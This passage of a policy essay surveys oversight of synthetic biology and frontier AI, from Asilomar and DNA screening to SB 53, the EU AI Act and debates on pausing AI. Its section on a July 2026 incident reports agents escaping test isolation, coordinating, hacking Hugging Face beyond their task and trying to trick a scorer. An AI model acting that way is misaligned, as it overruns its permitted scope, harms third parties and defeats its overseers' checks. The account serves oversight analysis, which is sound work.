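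At a rate of 3%, the microbe has probably escaped from about 60 of the 2,000 fields. If the regulator had approved 100,000 fields at once, it would have escaped from about 3,000. The limit therefore prevented most of the escapes, and the insurance can compensate affected neighbours. But if the microbe can multiply and travel downstream, 60 escapes might eventually do as much damage as 3,000. In that case, the regulator should have required a strain that cannot reproduce outdoors before allowing the first field trial.

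## How well has oversight of synthetic biology worked?

Biologists followed a similar sequence in the 1970s, when they first learned to move genes between species. They halted some experiments, resumed them under strict rules and relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Later attempts to oversee risky virus research and the sale of synthetic DNA have gone less smoothly.

### Asilomar and the first rules

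In the early 1970s, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that escaped bacteria might spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to hold off on the two kinds of gene-splicing that worried them most. One might have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. The request was not legally binding, but researchers seem to have respected it.

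About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait.

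The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines call for research institutions to set up biosafety committees (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, while companies followed them voluntarily. The US government has relied on research funding to control risky biology ever since.

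Researchers then tested the fears directly. In 1979, for example, they reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. NIH had begun to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. In 1982, US regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

Nobody has linked a serious outbreak to the experiments covered by the guidelines, but this does not show that the rules prevented one, because most of the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than scientists had feared. A stronger argument for Asilomar is that its excess caution did little harm, since the strictest limits lasted only a few years and NIH removed them once it had better evidence. Oversight was also unusually easy at the time because few laboratories could do the work and hardly any companies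 depended on it.

The organisers kept the meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Soviet scientists took part while their government was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The 1976 guidelines banned the release of engineered organisms into the environment, but nobody had worked out how to judge a proposed release. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, but a court blocked it because the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects. The test went ahead in 1987.

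The public had little say at Asilomar either. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until a panel of residents had studied them. The panel accepted the research with a few extra safeguards, which suggests that scientists had less to fear from public involvement than many of them thought.

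### From a pause to a ban on gain-of-function research

Rules for gain-of-function research have been harder to settle, partly because experts' estimates of the danger differ so widely. US policy has changed four times since 2014.

| Policy | What it covered | How officials weighed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | New federal funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals | Exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security |
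| 2017 review system | Health department funding for work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Case by case: benefits had to justify the risks, with no equally effective safer method |
| May 2025 order | Federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, plus other risky research abroad | Suspension first, with the weighing left to a later policy |
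| July 2026 policy | Federal funding for research on any biological agent that could lead to one of seven dangerous outcomes and serious harm to society | A ban on the most dangerous work and a review of possible cases |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at federal laboratories. It affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. The pause also gave the government time to commission Gryphon's assessment of the risks and benefits.

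Under the 2017 system, reviewers asked sensible questions about very few projects. The review committee saw only the proposals that funding agencies sent, and by 2022 it had reviewed three. NIH staff decided, for instance, that bat coronavirus experiments run by EcoHealth Alliance with the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not meet the definition for review, so the committee never considered them. In 2023, government auditors found that EcoHealth had submitted a progress report nearly two years late and that NIH had failed to follow up promptly. NIH says the viruses in those experiments were too different from the Covid-19 virus to have become it.

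A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Within days, NIH issued notices about ending or suspending research, but the new policy arrived more than ten months late. In the meantime, scientists whose work had stopped did not know what they would have to show to restart it.

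The July 2026 policy established the first explicit ban on such research, according to NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The seven outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment. If a study seeks one of them or has a substantial risk of producing it, and serious harm to society could follow, the government will not fund it. Work that only might produce such an outcome goes through several steps:

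1. The researcher declares in writing whether the project might qualify.
2. A committee at the researcher's institution helps to assess the risks and benefits and to plan changes that would keep the experiment from becoming dangerous.
3. A new national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides.
4. If the work takes a dangerous turn, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

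These steps address the main weakness of the 2017 system. The funding agencies must look for projects that researchers have wrongly ruled out, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. Institutions with federal life-science funding must also report risky work that someone else pays for.

The policy is less clear about benefits. Under the 2017 system, a large enough benefit could justify a very dangerous experiment. Now no benefit can justify an experiment once officials classify it as dangerous gain-of-function research. But according to a footnote in the United States Government policy, officials should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm to society when they apply the definition. Benefits can therefore still affect whether officials ban a project, and two reviewers could disagree about the same project. For example, scientists often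 make bacteria resistant to an antibiotic to study how resistance arises, and resistance is on the list of outcomes. Whether such a study needs review depends on how much harm reviewers think could follow.

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to have a group of officials monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their committees, so it is too early to know whether the policy will stop the right experiments. Officials must review the policy at least every four years.

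### Two decades of voluntary screening

Gain-of-function rules mainly govern scientists who work openly, while DNA synthesis screening is aimed at customers who might hide what they are doing. Concern grew in 2002, when researchers built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA without starting from a live virus. Some suppliers had already begun to compare orders with the DNA of dangerous pathogens. In 2006, a Guardian reporter had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The fragment was too short to be dangerous, but the purchase showed that suppliers' checks were patchy.

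Later that year, the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended mandatory screening standards and a rule requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead because it would be easier to update than a law and would not require a new regulator.

Companies did much of the early work. In 2009, two large suppliers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check on orders for synthetic DNA, but withdrew it within months after critics argued that it was less effective than the methods many firms already used. Five suppliers then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to have an expert review suspicious orders. This episode supports the idea that competition can sometimes raise standards, although suppliers outside the consortium remained free to do less.

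The government published its guidance in 2010 and promised to review it regularly. According to Epstein and colleagues, officials made no concerted attempt to review it until 2018, let that attempt lapse, and did not finish a revision until October 2023. Officials had preferred guidance because they could change it quickly, but they left it unchanged for 13 years while DNA synthesis became cheaper and more powerful.

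A 2015 study found that most suppliers followed the guidance, but following it did not guarantee effective screening. When researchers tested 38 suppliers in 2024, nearly all filled orders that the researchers thought should have raised concern. The consortium called the test misleading because suppliers knew the orders were connected to well-known laboratories at MIT. This is a fair objection to using the result to measure how easily a stranger could buy the same material, but it also shows how much can depend on a customer's reputation.

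In 2025, another team found that AI design tools could defeat some screening software. The team helped develop an update, after which the software missed only about 3% of the harmful test sequences. Regular testing is valuable because it can expose such weaknesses while there is still time to fix them.

### The 2024 framework and the letter

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set the first federal requirement in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders and customers. Suppliers would vouch for their own compliance. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the individual letters of DNA) from April 2025, and sequences as short as 50 from October 2026.

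The first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, in his order on gain-of-function research, the president directed OSTP to revise or replace this framework too, within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues considered the framework rescinded and reported confusion among researchers, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treated it as still in force. The order was meant to make enforcement stricter, but for more than a year it left the rules less certain than before.

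On 4 June 2026, scientists, DNA makers and AI executives published an open letter asking Congress to pass a law in its current session. The law would require DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check every request, verify customers and keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the first check. The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the DNA maker Twist Bioscience. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise the letter, gives the text and lists the signatories.

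The letter's signatories acknowledge that the evidence about AI's present contribution to biological threats is "genuinely mixed", and say that the case for screening does not depend on it. The breadth of support is impressive because the signatories disagree about much else in AI policy. Some of them also had an interest in the result. Suppliers that already screened would no longer have to compete with firms that didn't, and the AI executives were asking for a rule that would fall mainly on another industry. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but the AI companies' support for it is weak evidence of how they would respond to equally strict rules for their own products.

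### The policy of 5 November 2026

The White House issued its replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains how certification will work:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets standards for screening and tests the services that carry it out.
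2. A supplier sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a service that has passed.
3. The supplier also verifies its customers, reports flagged orders to the authorities and keeps records for at least eight years.
4. The health department, working with the agriculture department, publishes a list of suppliers that meet the requirements.

Replacing suppliers' own assurances with outside tests is the largest improvement on the 2024 framework. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who signed the June letter, called the move to verified screening real progress (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Benchtop machines will also have to block any job that a verified service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

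The penalties apply to the buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. False statements can lead to claims under the law against defrauding the government. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, notes that a later administration could revise the policy, as happened to the 2024 framework.

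The policy exempts buyers without federal funding. By one estimate, about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, and Hopkins puts the American share of worldwide purchases at 30% to 40%. If federally funded customers also make three-quarters of American purchases, the policy directly covers about 23% to 30% of the world market. Its effect could be larger, because a supplier that has to screen some customers may find it simpler to screen them all. However, people planning harm are unlikely to have federal funding, so the uncovered customers probably account for a larger share of the danger than of purchases.

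### Private buyers and other countries

Hopkins counts 18 federal actions on screening between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The 18 include reports, letters and unsuccessful bills, and none made any supplier screen its private customers, which only legislation is likely to do.

| Place | Who would have to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, S. 3741 | Every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the country | Introduced in the Senate in January 2026 |
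| European Union, Biotech Act | Every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand, Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | Guidance published in October 2024 |

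Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which would also have the Commerce Department draw up a list of dangerous sequences. The House of Representatives has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two bills and aims for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so supporters would have to reintroduce them.

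State laws could fill part of the gap. Since 2022, California has required its state university system to write guidance on buying from careful suppliers, and legislators there and in New York have introduced broader bills. A Maryland bill failed in 2021 after a technology trade group argued that suppliers needed one federal rule instead of a patchwork of state laws, but as of 2026 no federal rule covers the whole market.

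National rules can affect foreign suppliers that want American or European customers. Some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already belong to the screening consortium, although China has no national screening policy. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without saying so.

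Supporters do not expect complete coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030, and that 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also proposes keeping criminals unsure enough about which suppliers are careless that they could not easily find one. This uncertainty could deter people before coverage is complete, but it conflicts with the public's interest in knowing which companies are failing.

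### Costs, capacity and doubts

The cost of screening has risen relative to the price of DNA. Screening software is cheap to run, but experts have to investigate the orders it flags, and their wages have not fallen with the price of synthesis. If one order in 200 needs a $50 check, the checks add an average of 25 cents to each order, which is trivial for a $500 gene but 5% of the price of a $5 fragment. Screening shorter sequences brings in more of these cheap orders. Universities will also have to monitor purchases, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects this to create a great deal of extra work for their biosafety officers.

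A more immediate problem is that NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Suppliers cannot meet the requirements until NIST has verified a screening service, so a delay at NIST would hold up everything else. In 2023, a presidential order gave NIST and the Department of Homeland Security similar work on standards and testing, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NIST has made technical progress since then, and Hopkins considers its methods ready for wider use. It is much less certain that NIST will have the staff to test every service, keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date and run surprise checks.

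Some specialists doubt that screening addresses the main danger. They argue that building a pathogen takes practical skills that a novice cannot get from a parcel of DNA, and that institutions already supervise most people who have those skills. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports screening but points out that there are other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen. She also notes that the new policy does not cover synthesis machines already in use and only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange them.

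These are good reasons not to rely on screening alone, but weaker reasons to do without it. If universal screening cost the United States $100 million a year, and another pandemic cost the $16 trillion estimated for Covid-19, screening would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 160,000. Nobody can show that it would achieve this, but the reduction is so small that screening could miss most routes to a pandemic and still achieve it. The case for screening is strengthened by the trend in AI, which is making the missing skills easier to acquire.

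Gronvall would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Screening helps very little with accidents, because a respected laboratory with trained staff and a legitimate project would pass every check on its order, and one of its workers could still carry an infection home.

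## How well has oversight of frontier AI worked?

Universities that break the rules on dangerous pathogens can lose their federal research money. Frontier AI companies don't depend on that money, and no US law requires them to get approval before they train or release a model. Oversight comes instead from safety frameworks that companies write themselves, laws in California and the European Union, and voluntary agreements with the US government.

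| Form of oversight | Who decides whether a model goes ahead | On what evidence | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Company executives | Mostly the company's own tests | Nothing, unless a law enforces the framework |
| California's SB 53 | Company executives | The company's published framework and reports | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Company executives, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The company's tests and documents, plus the Commission's own evaluations | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue |
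| US federal testing framework | Company executives | Government tests before release, if the company agrees | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Company executives, with a board committee watching | Internal checks and an outside audit | No legal penalty |

### Company safety frameworks

Most leading developers have published a framework for models with dangerous abilities. The details differ, but the usual procedure has three steps:

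1. Staff test a new model for particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The framework sets a threshold for each ability.
2. If the model reaches a threshold, or the tests cannot rule it out, the company must add safeguards before release. These may include filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights.
3. Senior staff review the safeguards, and executives decide whether to release the model.

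Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without firm proof that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent in July.

Some companies were late in meeting other commitments. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and published one in August. Google released what it called an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report.

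OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their frameworks with competitors in mind. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability. Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train stronger models without adequate safeguards. It promised regular risk reports instead, and published a redacted one in August 2026.

Companies have mostly kept their promises to add safeguards to products they could still sell, but Anthropic dropped a promise that might have stopped it from training its next model. Frameworks have therefore been most reliable where they restricted companies least, although both companies slowed some of their training later in 2026.

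### Enforceable rules in California and Europe

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In their report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies publish more about their models and outsiders can check what they say. The state's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does more to make companies publish information than to help outsiders check it.

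Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Employees who report a catastrophic danger have legal protection. But developers do not have to be audited, and the state does not judge whether their frameworks are strict enough. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

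An early dispute showed how much SB 53 depends on the wording of companies' own frameworks. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the text was ambiguous. A regulator could have clarified the rule if it had written it, but under SB 53 the rule was written by OpenAI, the company accused of breaking it.

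The EU AI Act gives a public authority more power. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

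The two laws also differ greatly in their penalties. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $7.6 million an hour, so California's largest fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of its revenue. The EU's largest fine for the company would be about $2 billion if its revenue stayed at that rate for a year. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use its powers.

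Both laws try to limit the burden on innovation. California exempts smaller developers from most duties and requires disclosure instead of approval. The EU reserves its strictest duties for the largest models and for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. In 2026, it postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not prepare for rules whose technical standards were unfinished. In the meantime, people will have less protection if such software treats them unfairly. The EU did not delay the duties for frontier models.

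### Washington and the states

US federal policy has put more weight on speed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. After another attempt failed that December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose rules his officials considered too burdensome.

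The administration's 2026 proposal to Congress would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). A single national standard could spare start-ups from needing lawyers in dozens of states and prevent the strictest large state from in effect setting the rules for the whole country. But the 2025 attempts to override state laws would have removed state protections without replacing them with federal ones.

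Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas. He also thinks that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on frontier safety in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but thinks national rules could replace state ones on more ordinary matters, such as labelling AI-made content. This division would reduce the number of conflicting rules while leaving states free to respond to the most serious dangers.

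Federal officials test some models. In a single week in June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules, and two members of Congress circulated a bipartisan draft law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The order led to a voluntary testing framework in August. Companies can submit an advanced model to the government up to 30 days before release, and the capability threshold is classified (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

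Keeping the threshold secret may stop attackers from learning what most worries the government. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers have complained about the secrecy. A company that doesn't know the threshold will struggle to tell whether its model is near it, and the public cannot judge whether officials have set it sensibly.

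### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when running as agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little human help. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack without being told to. Many had received impossible test tasks, and their written reasoning described attempts to trick the automatic scorer. Some agents called the attack unethical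 in their reasoning and took no part, while others noted that it was outside their task and continued.

The attack did not raise any scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents had already found an answer the scorer would have accepted, but kept going because they wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check their methods.

OpenAI had early warnings in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and others reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, so the company repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents only after detecting suspicious activity on its network three days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents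 hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening.

OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the instructions and software used in its public products made attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less likely in some later tests.

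Most existing oversight did not cover this incident. Company frameworks focus on requirements before release, but the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The EU's duties mainly concern models on the European market. SB 53 covers internal models, but most categories in its definition of a critical incident require death or injury. The definition also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and lawyers could argue over whether this was one. Even if it was, the report would have gone to the state in confidence. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail.

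The outside investigation was unusually open, but OpenAI set its limits. Three researchers spent six days at the company and looked mainly at one week of activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their editing. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response, so they could not explain why the company missed the warnings.

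METR wants companies to keep a log of such incidents and open the most serious to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. US aviation investigators do similar work, but they can investigate without an airline's invitation.

OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, use tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also isolated its tests more strongly, moved staff to safety work and put its largest planned training run of one type on hold. These changes address the direct causes, but OpenAI could weaken them later without asking anyone.

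### The White House Accord

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had reached beyond their test environments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control and audit:

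1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

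The accord covers training as well as released products, which helps close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. The layers also check one another. At OpenAI, the first warnings did not reach the right leaders, and an auditor who reports directly to the board might have prevented that.

However, the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the board ignores it, the accord gives no official the power to step in. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that similar controls had not stopped OpenAI's agents.

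Leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, with mixed results. Two years later, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public behaviour matched those commitments. The average score was about half the available points overall and 17% for protecting model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders can't credit them for work they can't see.

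The signatories disagreed about what the accord had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws.

### The proposals to slow down

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

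Amodei took up the idea in September and gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had accelerated since about the summer. Second, although the Hugging Face attack did little damage, he feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR later found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That finding supports his first reason, but his forecast about the agents remains a personal judgement.

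The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Supporters included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented, and Washington dismissed the warning as a hoax.

In November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

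1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the model, and the government can block its release or stop its training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees.
4. The company waits, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one.
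5. A qualified agency blocks models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

The second and fifth principles would change the most. Executives currently make the final decision under almost every form of oversight. Parekh describes the combined effect of the two principles as close to a licence to train. The first principle would cover internal models such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

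The wait has attracted more attention but might slow progress very little, because the company could keep using its older model during it. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. A 90-day wait would then delay the next model by only 9 days, and a 14-day wait by less than two. If the old model made research just 1.2 times as fast, the 90-day wait would delay the next model by 36 days. The rule therefore mainly slows sudden jumps. This fits Amodei's aim of preventing AI from "accelerating out of control", but it would not provide the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the danger. That time would have to come mostly from the fifth principle.

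Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which does not apply to safety and security work. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 technical staff towards safety and security, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, and Anthropic's shorter wait suggests that a company will limit its own restraint while its rivals are free to continue.

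VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all asked for strict limits on the day Amodei published his plan. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. It called for shared limits on how far AI's abilities should exceed people's, which companies would raise only as safeguards prove effective. But Parekh notes that OpenAI's proposal includes no role for the government and no means of enforcement. If one company broke such an agreement, the others could do little except criticise it or speed up too.

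### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown can cite Amodei's own estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay could use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, and the extra year or two he would like is longer than the lead itself. If China did not slow down, its companies could be first to build the most dangerous systems, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Amodei proposes tightening controls on exports of advanced chips to China while seeking cooperation on safety, but nobody knows whether those controls would hold China back for long enough.

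Amodei acknowledges that delay also harms people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. By contrast, there has so far been no AI disaster to support the case for slowing down.

Officials with the power to stop a training run could use it to punish a company they disliked or protect one they favoured. Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. He has come to prefer capability thresholds to limits on the computing power used for research. Under such thresholds, a company could move faster by making its models safer, and demand for Nvidia's chips would not be directly reduced.

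These objections are strongest against a long slowdown by one country alone and weaker against risk assessments and outside evaluators, which need not delay a safe model much. The lack of a disaster is not very reassuring either, because in the Hugging Face attack a company went more than a week without noticing what hundreds of its own agents were doing.

### The case for a full pause

Others think Amodei's plan is much too weak. In October 2025, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was strong public support for building it. Developers would have to show that superintelligence was safe before building it, much as the Wingspread group would require for any dangerous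 activity.

Supporters of a ban doubt that careful management can make the technology safe. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei must believe competence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, a company could pass every audit in the accord and still build something uncontrollable.

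Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that developers can make it safe, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they could not. He also thinks there is a scientific reason to continue, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling advanced AI, whereas researchers can now see in detail how things go wrong with current models. This is a good argument for studying existing models, but it does not show that researchers need stronger ones yet.

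The two sides could test part of their disagreement. Amodei's position would become more convincing if a slower pace produced reliable ways to detect and prevent behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents. The case for stopping would be stronger if such behaviour kept returning in new forms despite better safeguards. People who already expect the first uncontrollable system to be fatal would not accept this test, because the worst result would come too late for anyone to act on it.

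A full pause would also require far more cooperation than anything in Amodei's five principles. It would fail if a single capable country refused to join, and governments would need ways to detect secret training. Some advocates concede that it would sacrifice benefits, give up the US lead and create new risks of abuse by governments. They accept these drawbacks because they expect the race to end in something worse.

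## Why do countries agree on a global risk and then do too little?

A full pause on AI would require governments to act together against a danger that none of them can remove alone. Governments often agree on such dangers and then do too little about them. At the 2009 Copenhagen summit, they accepted that the world should warm by less than 2°C, but the emission cuts they pledged were almost certain to miss that target (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*).

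### Free riding

A global public good is a benefit, such as a lower pandemic risk, that every country enjoys whether or not it contributed. Each country therefore has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit while letting others contribute.

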